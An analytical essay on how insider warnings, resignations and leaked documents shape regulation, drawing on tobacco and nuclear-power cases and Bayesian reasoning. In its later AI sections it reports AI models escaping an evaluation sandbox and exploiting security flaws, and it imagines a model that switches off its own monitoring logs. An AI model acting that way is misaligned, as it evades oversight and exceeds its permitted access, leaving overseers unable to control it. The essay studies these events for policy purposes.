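Most employees, like Coxon in pretraining, see only part of what their company knows, and security measures may mean they see even less. Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to the cryptography findings, and Stix and colleagues recommend that companies limit who can use their most advanced internal models. Both are sensible precautions against theft and misuse, but they leave fewer people able to recognise and report a problem.

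Stix and colleagues suggest that even developers may discover what an internal model can do only by using it, and notice safety problems only after something fails. A worried employee may then have the same incomplete evidence as her managers but interpret it more pessimistically.

Colleagues also disagree about how worried to be. According to Marks, senior staff at Anthropic tend to be more worried than junior staff. This may be because senior staff have better information, or because worried employees are more likely to stay and be promoted. An official who hears from one employee cannot easily tell whether most of her colleagues share her view or only a handful do.

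Insiders have the least authority when they predict the distant future. Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (16 October 2026) compares the views of the company's staff and American adults, both polled in August. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. But the two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do.

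The staff did not rate present AI more highly than the public did, so secret knowledge of stronger models probably doesn't explain their confidence, though they may have been thinking only of released models. It seems more likely that the two groups extrapolate differently from similar facts. Staff have watched several generations of models improve at close range, which is a good reason to expect further improvement. But people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to take a job at Anthropic.

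Lab staff may well be right to expect more of AI than the public does. By December the NSA and its partner agencies were saying that frontier models had solved some of the most complex open problems in mathematics, which makes the public's expectations look too low. But even someone who can forecast what AI will be able to do may not know whether it will kill people. That depends on how companies, governments and the models themselves behave, and working at a frontier developer doesn't give anyone privileged knowledge of all three.

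### The facts that only an insider can supply

Insiders matter least for dangers that a tester can measure, such as a model's ability to hack or to break codes. Governments have people who can run those tests, and companies have sometimes reported alarming results unprompted. An employee matters here mainly if the company hides a model or gives the testers a weaker version.

Insider warnings matter much more when the danger is that a company loses control of a model it is using internally. The evidence would be in permissions, monitoring logs and near misses, and a government that tests the released version months later might find nothing wrong. The company may also have misread the evidence in good faith, and its official reports would then be honest but misleading.

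In either case, some facts concern the company's own conduct, and it has good reason to keep them to itself:

- when managers first learned of a danger, and how long they waited to tell anyone
- which tests the company skipped, and which results it left out of its reports
- who objected to a decision, and why managers overruled them
- whether the company kept a private promise, such as a pause in its cryptographic research

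An auditor or an investigator with a subpoena could find some of this in the company's records, but would first have to know what to ask for. An employee could tell them what to request without copying any documents. For an official deciding whether to stop a training run, the most useful disclosure might be that a particular test result exists and that the company hasn't handed it over.

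## Documents against expressed concern: tobacco and AI

An insider who knows an important fact still has to persuade officials that it is true, and can usually do this better with a copied document than with a statement of concern. The best-known example is the American tobacco industry, where leaked papers helped states win settlements worth about $246 billion over 25 years. But Congress didn't give a regulator power over cigarettes until 15 years after the main leak, and it never banned them.

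### What the companies wrote in private

The most important papers came from Brown & Williamson, then the third-largest American cigarette maker, and its parent company, British American Tobacco (BAT). PBS's *A Package from Mr. Butts* describes them as a history of the industry's activities since a 1953 conference at the Plaza. Stanton Glantz, a professor of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), received 4,000 pages of them. In *Stubbing out the truth*, Glantz (1996) writes that by the early 1960s both companies knew that nicotine was addictive and that smoking probably caused cancer. By his account, BAT's scientists studied these questions honestly and were years ahead of the universities. Their managers hoped to find and remove whatever in the smoke caused disease.

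At a company conference in Southampton in 1962, Sir Charles Ellis of BAT called nicotine "a very fine drug", according to PBS's *Act I, Scene 2*. On 17 July 1963, Brown & Williamson's chief lawyer, Addison Yeaman, wrote a memo about the US Surgeon General's forthcoming report on smoking. Yeaman wrote that nicotine was addictive and that the company was therefore "in the business of selling nicotine". He wanted the industry to pay for serious cancer research, although he thought the odds were "greatly against" proving that smoke was harmless. He also suggested that the industry voluntarily add a warning label, partly because smokers who had seen a warning would find it harder to sue.

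*Addison Yeaman Memo*, from the American documentary series Frontline, reproduces long extracts but goes too far in saying that Yeaman admitted cigarettes cause lung cancer. He listed lung cancer, heart disease and emphysema as charges that "we will assume" the Surgeon General's committee would make, and added that the company challenged them. Only the sentence about addiction was plainly his own view.

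The committee behind the 1964 Surgeon General's report had asked the tobacco companies for everything relevant they knew. According to the University of Pittsburgh, the companies withheld what they knew about nicotine, and the report barely mentioned it. No Surgeon General's report compared tobacco addiction with addiction to heroin and cocaine until 1988.

In April 1994, tobacco executives were still telling Congress that cigarettes were not addictive and that the evidence linking smoking to cancer was inconclusive. According to *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, Philip Morris, the market leader, argued to a federal advisory committee that year that scientists had no agreed definition of addiction, and that whether a substance was addictive was therefore largely a matter of opinion.

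### The leak

On 12 May 1994, less than a month after the executives testified, a box of papers arrived at Glantz's office. The return address was "Mr. Butts", a cigarette character in the comic strip *Doonesbury*. The papers came from Merrell Williams, a paralegal who had copied them while working for one of Brown & Williamson's law firms. Dick Scruggs, a lawyer, and Mike Moore, the attorney general of Mississippi, passed Williams's papers to Congress, according to Frontline.

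Glantz let reporters, officials and lawyers copy the papers, and then gave them to his university's library. Brown & Williamson said the documents were stolen and demanded them back, sent private investigators to watch the library, and sued. It lost, and the library put the papers on the internet. In July 1995 the *Journal of the American Medical Association* gave almost a whole issue to five articles about the papers. One of these articles, *Nicotine and addiction* (1995), found that staff at the two companies had studied and discussed nicotine's effects as a drug from 1962 to 1984.

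More than 30 commercial book publishers turned down Glantz's manuscript. Their lawyers agreed that the tobacco companies couldn't win a libel suit, but getting even a frivolous suit dismissed would be expensive.

A second insider, Brown & Williamson's former head of research and development Jeffrey Wigand, gave sworn evidence in Mississippi's lawsuit against the industry, and in 1996 he publicly accused the company of manipulating its tobacco. The leaked papers stopped in the mid-1980s, before Wigand joined the company, so he could describe later practices that they didn't cover.

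### The papers in court

Mississippi, Minnesota, Florida and Texas each sued the tobacco industry in 1994 to recover the cost of treating smokers, according to the UCSF Industry Documents Library, and the other states followed. Courts could make the companies hand over more documents, and the leak probably helped the states' lawyers decide what to request. Minnesota's case alone made millions of documents public. In one from 1963, a Brown & Williamson researcher told BAT that the company was trying to breed tobacco with "any level of nicotine desired", as Multinational Monitor's *Smoking Guns II* reports.

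Brown & Williamson replied that many of its studies were pure science with no commercial use. But *Secret Papers Detail Big Tobacco’s Search for Stronger Nicotine*, the Los Angeles Times article that reported this reply, also lists nine American brands that contained a high-nicotine tobacco called Y-1. A document can give investigators another fact to check, in this case what was in the cigarettes.

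Juries also responded to the leaked papers. In 1963 Yeaman noted that the companies had won all but one of the smokers' lawsuits that reached judgment, usually by arguing that smokers accepted the risk. He worried that a jury might decide that the seller had "lulled" the smoker. In August 1996 a Florida jury awarded $750,000 to a smoker with lung cancer, and Glantz credits the leaked papers with a key role in the verdict.

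By the end of 1998 all the states had settled with the tobacco companies. Four settled individually for a total of $40 billion, and in November the other 46 accepted about $206 billion over 25 years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Tobacco Products* (2008). The companies also accepted some limits on advertising, but the settlement gave no federal regulator new power.

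The federal government sued the tobacco companies in 1999 (Congressional Research Service, 2013) and won in August 2006. Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had broken a law against racketeering. She found that they had lied to the public for more than 50 years, suppressed research and destroyed documents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. She ordered them to stop using words such as "light" and "low-tar" and to publish corrections. They also had to keep releasing their litigation papers for another 15 years, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc., et al*. But an appeals court had ruled out stronger remedies midway through the trial, and the companies' appeals delayed the corrections until 2017, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*.

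The leak may only have sped up these cases. Once a state had sued, its lawyers could demand internal papers whether or not Williams had copied any. But without the leak, they would have known less about which papers existed, and the company would have had the advantage of knowing exactly what they were missing.

### The papers in Washington

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted to regulate cigarettes as devices for delivering a drug. The law required it to show that cigarettes were "intended" to affect the body, but the companies had never advertised them that way. FDA officials reviewed thousands of pages of internal company papers and concluded that the manufacturers had designed their products to deliver addictive doses of nicotine. On 28 August 1996 the agency issued a rule that restricted sales and marketing to minors. Glantz cites press reports that the journal articles helped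 persuade President Bill Clinton to let the FDA go ahead.

The papers had therefore contributed to binding rules, the fourth rung of the response ladder, within 27 months. But the Supreme Court struck them down on 21 March 2000, by five votes to four. The majority accepted that the FDA had "amply demonstrated" that tobacco seriously threatened public health (opinion on FindLaw). But they reasoned that the law required the FDA to keep unsafe devices off the market, so if it had authority over cigarettes, it would have to ban them. Congress had passed six laws since 1965 that assumed cigarettes would stay on sale.

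As a result, the better the agency proved the danger, the less plausible its claim to authority became. The majority also saw no need to decide whether the FDA had understood "intended" correctly, even though the internal papers had helped most on that question.

Congress could have solved the problem two years earlier. In June 1997 the companies and the states had agreed on a larger settlement, worth $368.5 billion, that would have written the FDA's rule into law. It needed an act of Congress, and Senator John McCain's bill to enact it raised the price to $516 billion. The companies spent $40 million on advertisements calling the bill a tax increase, and the Senate rejected it on 17 June 1998 after four weeks of debate. Senators had argued about how to spend the money, how to compensate tobacco growers and how much to pay the states' lawyers, but according to the Congressional Research Service,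 they didn't debate the FDA's powers.

In response to the Court's decision, the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act gave the FDA express authority over tobacco in 2009 (Congressional Research Service, 2010). Earlier versions came out of months of negotiation that took account of both public health groups and Philip Morris. The act judged tobacco rules by whether they protected public health rather than whether the product was safe and effective (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Tobacco Regulation*). This let the agency regulate cigarettes without having to ban them.

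By then 15 years had passed since the box reached Glantz, and 46 since Yeaman wrote his memo. The papers may have helped in Congress by ruining the companies' credibility and making lawsuits more expensive for them, which gave Philip Morris a reason to accept regulation. It is hard to tell how much the papers contributed, because so much else had changed in 15 years.

Courts responded faster mainly because judges have to decide the cases brought to them, and have to decide them on the evidence. The states and the Justice Department could also use existing laws. Congress had no duty to decide anything, and its members had to consider tobacco growers. Some Republicans in Congress even tried to cut off Glantz's federal research funding.

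The FDA also did not want to ban tobacco, because it thought a ban would leave more than 40 million addicted people looking for treatment and create a huge black market. Stopping the training of an AI model would be easier in this respect, because people could keep using the models they already had.

### Why a document can outweigh a statement

Yeaman wrote his memo 31 years before the hearing at which the executives denied that cigarettes were addictive, so he couldn't have been trying to influence it. An insider who speaks up during a dispute usually wants a particular outcome, and listeners have to allow for that.

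He was also writing in confidence to people on his own side, so he had good reason to be accurate and no reason to make the company look bad. The same sentence about nicotine would have proved very little if a campaigner had written it.

A document can also be easier to authenticate, because it usually has a date and named recipients, and other copies may turn up elsewhere. Brown & Williamson made authentication unnecessary when it demanded the return of its "stolen" papers, which implied that they were genuine.

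Finally, a document can show what a company knew and when. Scientists outside the industry could prove that smoking was addictive, but not that cigarette makers had known it for decades. Yeaman's memo made it much harder to believe that the 1994 denials were an honest mistake. This mattered in court, where the difference between an error and a lie can decide a case.

Documents have weaknesses too. Nobody can cross-examine a memo, and Frontline's reading of Yeaman shows how easily a sympathetic reader can find a confession that isn't there. Documents can also help the company. In slides from 1995, Philip Morris's scientists privately doubted that nicotine alone explained why people smoke, which was close to what the company was telling the public. Someone who had seen only those slides might have concluded that the company was sincere.

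People who expect leaks also write less down. According to Glantz, the tobacco industry increasingly controlled what its scientists could study and write, to avoid creating records that opponents could use in court. An AI company could do the same after an embarrassing leak. A lack of incriminating documents would then be poor evidence that its models were safe, and its staff would find it harder to learn about problems.

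### A worked example

Bayes' rule is a formula for how much new evidence should change a belief. It can show roughly how much stronger a memo might be as evidence than a resignation. The numbers in this example are made up, because nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 5% chance that a model in training is dangerous enough to justify stopping. This starting belief is the official's *prior*. Out of 1,000 similar models, the official would expect 50 to be dangerous and 950 to be safe.

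Suppose a researcher resigns in alarm over 30% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. That makes 15 resignations over dangerous models and 95 over safe ones. If the official hears of a resignation and knows nothing else, the chance that the model is dangerous is 15 out of 110, or about 14%. This updated belief is the *posterior*. It is still low because safe models are much more common and account for most of the resignations.

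An internal memo reporting a serious danger might leak for 40% of dangerous models and only 2% of safe ones. With 50 dangerous models and 950 safe ones, that gives 20 memos about dangerous models and 19 about safe ones. The chance that a model with a leaked memo is dangerous is therefore 20 out of 39, or about 51%.

The percentages matter only through their ratio. The resignation is three times as likely if the danger is real (30% against 10%), and the memo is twenty times as likely (40% against 2%). If *p* is the prior and *L* is this ratio, then:

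posterior = *pL* / (*pL* + 1 − *p*)

This is 0.15 / 1.10 for the resignation and 1 / 1.95 for the memo, which matches the results of counting models.

Whether a 14% or 51% probability of danger is enough to justify stopping a model depends on the harm each mistake would do. Let *C* be the harm from stopping a safe model and *D* the harm from letting a dangerous one continue. Stopping is the better choice when the probability of danger is greater than *C* / (*C* + *D*). If letting a dangerous model continue is three times as bad as stopping a safe one, the threshold is 25%, so the memo (51%) is enough to justify stopping the model but the resignation (14%) isn't.

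The threshold falls as the possible harm grows. If a dangerous model is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and the resignation alone is enough. If it is more than nineteen times as bad, the threshold is below 5%, so the official should have stopped the run before anyone resigned. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone may therefore see little point in waiting for a memo. Sceptics can fairly reply that this reasoning would justify stopping almost anything, as long as somebody can imagine a terrible enough outcome.

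Responses that cost a company less also have lower thresholds. An inspection costs much less than a halt, so it might be worth ordering at 10%. In this example, the resignation justifies an inspection, which might uncover the memo.

The prior matters as well:

| Prior | After the resignation | After the memo |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 17% |
| 5% | 14% | 51% |
| 20% | 43% | 83% |

With a threshold of 25%, an official who starts at 1% won't stop the run even after reading the memo, while one who starts at 20% will stop it after the resignation. They could disagree about what to do even if they agreed completely about how strong the evidence is.

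### Why ten colleagues are not ten witnesses

When several colleagues publicly agree with a person who has resigned, treating each statement as independent evidence can overstate the probability of danger. Suppose three people speak up, and each statement is three times as likely if the danger is real. Multiplying the ratios gives 27, which would raise the official's estimate from 5% to 59%, more than the memo did. With ten people, the same calculation would raise it above 99.9%.

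This can't be right, because it would let an official become almost sure of a danger after hearing from one worried team. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the statements are independent, meaning that if you already knew whether the model was dangerous, hearing one person's view wouldn't help you predict the next person's. Colleagues rarely meet this condition. They have seen the same test results and discussed them, and some chose the employer because they already shared its worries. If they are replying to one another in public, they may also be encouraging each other to speak.

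Suppose instead that once the first person has spoken, each colleague is 90% likely to agree if the danger is real and 80% likely to agree if it isn't. Each colleague's agreement has a likelihood ratio of only 1.125, so three people raise the probability from 5% to about 17%, barely more than the first person did alone.

The 1,300 or so signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* were good evidence that the worry was common in the industry, but much weaker evidence that it was correct. Two people who have seen different things can provide better evidence than a hundred who have seen the same thing. If a security engineer reads a model's logs, an outside evaluator runs separate tests, and they reach the same conclusion without having talked, an official should take that conclusion very seriously. Their agreement is even stronger evidence if one of them had expected to find nothing.

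The same caution applies to documents. The 4,000 pages in Glantz's box all came from one corporate family, and many repeated the same few findings. The later lawsuits strengthened the evidence partly because they also opened competing companies' files.

### The documents in the AI cases

AI insiders have disclosed few documents, and those few, such as OpenAI's exit papers and Meta's chatbot policy, were mostly about how companies behaved. Neither the Right to Warn letter nor Coxon's resignation came with any documents.

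The most useful documents so far may be emails in which two OpenAI employees warned executives about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face incident. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, reproduces the opening of the *New York Times* story about the emails. Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, had been asking OpenAI and Anthropic about their security lapses since August. *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) shows that when the companies replied, he could complain only that they hadn't been open enough. After the *Times* story appeared, he and 19 other House Democrats could point to a specific omission. They wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October that OpenAI's reply of 31 August hadn't mentioned the employees' warnings, according to Constantin (2026),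 in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

The lawmakers said OpenAI had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and they also asked it to maintain the pause until independent oversight was in place. They were asking for something close to a halt, which was further than most members of Congress had gone in response to Coxon. But the letter had no legal force, and the emails were only one reason for it. The lawmakers were also responding to the security incidents themselves and to OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers.

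None of these papers shows that a particular model was too dangerous to go on training. A decisive one would need to be much more specific. For Corvane, the hypothetical company whose half-trained model learned to switch off its monitoring logs, it might be a leaked memo reporting that the model did this in 14 of 200 trials and describing how the staff ran them. The memo would also record that the chief executive read the results on 24 February and decided to continue. On 1 March, Corvane would have told the public that it had seen no sign of such behaviour.

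An agency could repeat those trials. The date would keep managers from claiming they didn't know, and the public statement might break consumer-protection law even if no law covered the danger itself. A memo that said only that "several of us are very worried about this model" would help the agency little more than a resignation would.

Getting such a memo out would be risky. According to Constantin, OpenAI reportedly fired the three researchers after checking their personal phones and finding disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. The three deny passing on confidential information, but an employee who reads about the case may still decide not to copy any documents, leaving officials with only her word.

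### Forecasts and measurements

A serious objection to comparing AI with tobacco is that people already knew cigarettes were dangerous when Williams copied his papers. Smoking had killed enormous numbers of people, and the FDA put the toll at more than 400,000 Americans a year. The papers mattered because they showed that the companies had known. An AI memo would have to establish the danger as well as the company's knowledge of it. If the danger is that some future model will escape human control, the memo can contain only a forecast, and being confidential doesn't make a forecast more reliable.

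This is true of some AI documents. An internal memo predicting disaster by 2030 would prove that its author was sincere, but the author could still be wrong. The memo would also be weaker evidence than a similar one from a tobacco company, because AI safety teams are paid to imagine what could go wrong. They probably write alarming memos about safe models fairly often, so the ratio in the worked example would be well below twenty for such a memo.

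But a test result records something that has already happened. In late May, OpenAI staff saw models leaving their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and let the evaluation run, according to the company's own report on the Hugging Face incident (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) also reports that the company missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws. If an employee had leaked a record of the May escapes in June, officials would have had evidence of a fault before it harmed anyone outside OpenAI.

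They would still have had to judge how much worse it could get. An escape from a sandbox is far from a catastrophe, and people who accept the same record can disagree about how far. BAT's scientists faced a smaller version of this problem when they had to infer from laboratory work what smoke would do to people over decades.

Officials could check a leaked AI test result by repeating the test, as long as they could get access to the same model. A model that misbehaved in 14 of 200 trials will probably misbehave again if someone repeats the trials, so officials wouldn't have to trust the person who leaked the result. Regulators who read the tobacco papers couldn't run a test to find out what Brown & Williamson had known in the 1960s, and had to wait for courts to open more files.

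## Warnings before an accident: nuclear power

Nuclear regulators have powers that tobacco regulators lacked in the 1990s. They license each plant, send in inspectors and can order it to close, as the NRC did at Peach Bottom in 1987. Yet when four engineers resigned in early 1976 to warn that American reactors were dangerous, the agency didn't close any in response. Two later informants made much narrower complaints, one about refuelling in Connecticut and the other about inspection records in Japan, and both led to shutdowns.

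### The resignations of 1976

Robert Pollard coordinated the NRC's licensing review of Indian Point 3, a reactor in New York State. On 13 January 1976 he handed in his resignation a few minutes before CBS interviewed the agency's chairman, William Anders. Anders learned of it during filming, according to an NRC press release (1976). Pollard said he could not "in conscience remain silent about the perils" of the country's nuclear programme, as CSIT Newsletter's *News, notes, & comment* (1976) reported.

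Three middle managers, Dale Bridenbaugh, Richard Hubbard and Gregory Minor, left General Electric's nuclear division on 2 February. According to Time's *The San Jose Three*, Hubbard had designed control rooms, Minor had been responsible for safety and control systems, and Bridenbaugh had led an industry group that reviewed containment, the equipment meant to hold in radiation after an accident. They said they would campaign full time for Proposition 15, a June ballot measure to restrict nuclear power in California. In his resignation letter, Minor (1976) called reactors and nuclear weapons a danger to "all life on this planet", without naming a faulty reactor, and said he was confident that an informed public would turn against nuclear power.

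Time wondered why the three men had left when they did. All of them belonged to the Creative Initiative Foundation, a Californian group devoted to reverence for life, and Bridenbaugh admitted that its classes might have "sensitized" them to nuclear hazards. General Electric said they had never raised any broad concern with management, but the men said they had told their superiors about their doubts. Their involvement in the group may explain the timing, but it has little bearing on whether the reactors were safe.

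Pollard gave the regulator much more to check. Pollard (1976), in *Report on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission Reactor Safety Review Process*, described four problems at Indian Point:

- Pipes that pass through the containment need valves that lock shut or close automatically in an accident. Many of the pipes at Indian Point 3 didn't have the arrangements that federal criteria specified.
- Water released in an accident could flood valves that operators needed to control it. The owner, Consolidated Edison, proposed to raise only a few of the valve motors above the expected water level.
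- A burst pipe could make a coolant pump spin so fast that its flywheel broke up and flew apart, possibly damaging the containment.
- Cables for main and backup safety systems ran too close together, so one failure could disable both.

When Pollard asked the agency's containment experts about the first problem, they said they knew the design didn't meet the criteria. They told him other licensed plants were no different and it was too late to require changes. He therefore accused the regulator of knowingly licensing a plant with faults, a more serious charge than overlooking them.

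### The reply that nothing was new

Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy began hearings on 18 February, sixteen days after the General Electric resignations, which almost certainly triggered them. The hearings ran until 4 March, and the record, *Investigation of charges relating to nuclear reactor safety* (1976), fills 1,797 pages. But the committee was hardly neutral. Nader, in *Sen. Pastore's Dramatic Finale*, described its chairman, John Pastore, as the Senate's leading promoter of atomic power for two decades.

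Consolidated Edison's chairman said Indian Point had operated for twelve years without harming the public, according to Time's *Weighing the Evidence*. The NRC (1976) told a New York congressman that Pollard's points "are not new" and that a special task group had found that the agency had adequately considered each one. The NRC reached the same conclusion about the three engineers' concerns. At a public meeting in March, General Electric said the engineers' efforts had not produced "a single new issue", according to a transcript by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, *Working Group No. 4* (1976).

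The transcript also shows that General Electric accepted some of the engineers' facts. The engineers had warned that while a plant was running, operators couldn't detect cracks in the feedwater spargers, the pipes that distribute water inside the reactor. The company had inspected twenty plants and found such cracks in six. It agreed that operators couldn't see them during operation, but argued that a large failure would show up as uneven power across the core.

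The engineers also said that General Electric had tested its emergency core spray, which cools the fuel if a reactor loses water, only in cold air. European tests suggested that steam could interfere with the spray. The company confirmed that it used cold tests but said it had also tested single nozzles in steam. It had learned of the Swedish results in May 1974 and found that steam narrowed the spray considerably from some of its nozzles and hardly at all from others. It argued that this mattered little because the sprays from so many nozzles overlapped, and because water rising from below would cool the fuel even if the spray failed. The two sides disagreed mainly about how much the facts mattered, which a congressional committee was poorly equipped to judge.

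The NRC's expert advisers gave a more careful answer than either the agency or the company. Moeller (1976), in *Response to Questions Regarding ACRS Testimony*, told Congress that six of the points were new to the advisers. One was the core spray tests. Regulatory staff at the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, had discussed these with General Electric in September 1974, but the advisers never received the minutes. Pollard's report had also quoted a statement that one of the advisers' subcommittees was "appalled" by Indian Point 2's wiring. The advisers found no record of this, although they had been dissatisfied with the wiring and the owner had made changes. Pollard had weakened a sound point by relying on a word that someone else had put in the file.

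"Not new" was a poor answer to Pollard, because he was complaining about how the agency had handled problems it already knew about. It was also awkward for the industry. In a September memo, Hanauer (1972), a government safety official, had urged the government to discourage containments in which steam bubbles through a pool of water and condenses. He suggested no longer accepting the design for new construction permits after about two years. General Electric used this design, and in 1976 the company and the plant owners were still checking whether older versions could withstand forces that later tests had revealed, while reactors kept running.

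Pollard's evidence also had a weakness, because the federal criteria specified four valve arrangements but allowed others if the design was acceptable "on some other defined basis". The NRC decided what the "intent" of the criteria was, so it could say that Indian Point met it.

### Proposition 15 and California's laws

Proposition 15 would have forced nuclear plants to cut their output unless accident victims were guaranteed full compensation and California's legislature found, by a two-thirds vote, that reactors and waste storage were safe. If fully applied, it could have closed every plant in the state by June 1987, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Fallout from the California Nuclear Initiative* (1976). Voters rejected it by two to one on 8 June 1976, after a campaign in which opponents had $7 million to spend and supporters had $1 million.

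The money probably wasn't the only reason. Pacific Gas and Electric, a utility with an obvious interest in the result, concluded in *California's Proposition 15* that voters found the measure too drastic. A survey by Hensler and Hensler (1981), in *Science policy by referendum*, found that most respondents knew very little about nuclear plants, and that how much they knew was almost unrelated to whether they approved of nuclear power. The second finding counts against Minor's belief that an informed public would reject it.

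Six days before the vote, the legislature passed three milder bills. Two of them in effect barred new plants until the federal government had identified workable technology to reprocess fuel and dispose of high-level waste, and the third ordered a study. The bills exempted existing plants. These were binding rules, the fourth rung of the response ladder, and they have lasted. About fifty years later, the Sierra Club's *Happy Birthday, Nuclear Safeguards Act* (2026) celebrated the waste requirement, while the Washington Examiner's *Nearly 50-year-old law hamstrings nuclear energy in California* (2025) complained that it was still blocking new plants.

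The four engineers deserve little credit for these laws. Proposition 15 already existed when the General Electric engineers resigned to campaign for it, and the legislature more likely offered something milder because of the threat that it would pass. The bills also didn't mention reactor safety, the subject on which the engineers had inside knowledge. Environmental Law Reporter's long account of the campaign, published that August, doesn't mention the resignations.

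The wider retreat from nuclear power had also begun before any of the engineers resigned. American utilities ordered a record 44 reactors in 1973 but only 11 between 1975 and 1978, according to Walker's history of the accident, *Three Mile Island*. Higher borrowing costs and weaker demand for electricity explain most of the drop. Opponents were also well organised, and in 1974 Ralph Nader called for a halt to all construction. The engineers became respectable new witnesses for this movement and may have won it some votes, but at most they sped up the retreat.

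Congress later made it illegal for nuclear employers to punish workers who report safety concerns. The resignations may have helped, since Pollard had accused the NRC of disregarding its staff's views, and interest from members of Congress led GAO to examine whether the agency's reviewers could dissent without suffering for it. But the four had resigned in order to speak, rather than being fired for speaking, and a ban on retaliation does little for people who choose to resign.

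### The warnings before Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had the most serious accident in the history of American commercial nuclear power. President Carter's commission of investigation, usually called the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, John Kemeny, found that several people had foreseen the accident (President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, 1979).

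In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, which, like Three Mile Island, had a reactor built by Babcock & Wilcox. Coolant escaped, but the water level rose in the pressuriser, the tank that controls the reactor's pressure, which could mislead operators into thinking the reactor had plenty of water. Bert Dunn, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, warned the company 13 months before the Three Mile Island accident that operators needed more precise instructions. His warning "fell between the cracks", as the Kemeny Commission put it. The commission thought the company could have prevented the accident by acting on the warning.

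Such valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before the accident. The company did not tell its customers about the failures or highlight them in its training. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority had also raised questions about operators in a report, and James Creswell, an NRC inspector, had given warnings, but both went unheeded. The commission concluded that the company and the regulator had each disregarded several warnings.

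Dunn's warning was internal, so it doesn't count as insider alarm. It was also far more modest than anything the four engineers had said in 1976. He wanted better instructions for one kind of event, which would have cost almost nothing, and people could agree with him without accepting that nuclear power was a mistake. But no rule required the company to answer him, and no outsider knew there was an issue to ask about.

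The engineers of 1976 had come close to identifying the same problem. One of Moeller's six points was the need to update operator training simulators. NRC staff had already considered this, decided it was not a problem and stopped working on it, which is why the advisers had never heard of it. Three years later, the Kemeny Commission found that some of Three Mile Island's key emergency procedures were inadequate and could confuse operators.

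The commission also found that the NRC was so preoccupied with licensing that it had not given safety first priority. It found that when a problem applied to several plants, the agency labelled it "generic" and could then license an individual plant without solving it. The NRC said it improved its oversight after the accident. But the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, analysed the agency's own data in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) and found that some "high priority" safety issues had stayed open for nearly 20 years.

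### George Galatis and Millstone

George Galatis was an engineer at Northeast Utilities, which ran the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut. When Millstone 1 shut down to refuel, workers moved all the hot fuel from the core into a storage pool at once. The safety documents supporting the plant's licence treated this as an exceptional step, but the company did it routinely. The pool's cooling system might not have been able to remove the heat.

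Galatis first tried to fix this within the company. Two memos to the company in March 1994 supported him and suggested rewarding him "for his willingness to work within the NU system", according to Time's *Nuclear Warriors*. The company set up another task force but did not change the cooling system. Galatis suffered several years of harassment and intimidation, according to the anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear.

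On 21 August 1995 he and a citizens' group, We the People, petitioned the NRC. They alleged that the company had knowingly violated Millstone 1's licence for about 20 years, and asked the agency to refuse the company's request to amend the licence on refuelling (summarised in NRC 1996). Having requested the amendment, the company could only awkwardly argue that the licence already allowed what it was doing.

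The NRC's inspectors and headquarters officials had known about the practice since at least 1987, Time reported, and Galatis suspected that they were quietly coaching the company through the paperwork. A separate inquiry by the agency's Inspector General, whose office investigates the NRC itself, proved decisive. On 5 December the Acting Inspector General said publicly that the company might have broken its licence requirements, according to the NRC.

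The two investigations substantiated the allegations and found possible similar problems at the company's three other Connecticut reactors, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Containment Design Flaw at DC Cook Nuclear Plant*. The NRC then reviewed refuelling practices at every operating reactor in the country. Shutdowns at Millstone in 1995 and 1996 followed the disclosure, and by late 1999 the owner was decommissioning Unit 1. Officials had ignored the refuelling practice for at least eight years, and it is hard to see what other than the petition made them act, though money may well have influenced the decision to retire an old reactor.

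### Kei Sugaoka and Tokyo Electric

Kei Sugaoka, who had inspected Japanese reactors for General Electric, wrote to Japan's nuclear safety officials on 3 July 2000 to report that Tokyo Electric Power Company had falsified reports about cracks at its Fukushima No. 1 plant. He gave his real name and address. The next day officials asked the company to check. It replied the same day that it couldn't confirm the problem, and an inspection in September found nothing, according to The Japan Times' *Agency named Tepco informant* (2002).

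The officials had also given the company his name, in breach of government policy. When critics later asked why the case had made almost no progress for two years, the agency said it had needed time to protect the informant and hadn't been sure it had the right to investigate, according to a Japanese newsletter carried by NIRS, an anti-nuclear group.

The inspection may have failed because the company had destroyed the records and repaired the equipment. But Modern Power Systems' *More utilities drawn into inspection scandal* reports that Sugaoka stayed in touch with the regulator and told it about a second case. In November 2001 the ministry contacted General Electric, which then began its own inquiry. General Electric's records gave investigators a source that Tokyo Electric didn't control.

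The company and the regulator made the affair public on 29 August 2002. Within weeks, the company had admitted falsifying 29 safety reports and was due to shut five reactors for inspections, and its president had said he would resign, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Cracks in Japan's energy sector*. Investigators then found that in 1991 and 1992 staff had ordered workers to pump air into the containment of Fukushima I-1 so it would pass a leak test. The regulator planned to suspend that reactor for a year, the heaviest penalty short of cancelling its licence, according to *Tepco reactor faces one-year suspension*. The company had hoped to keep two other reactors there running, but agreed to shut them when the local prefecture called for thorough inspections, NS Energy reported.

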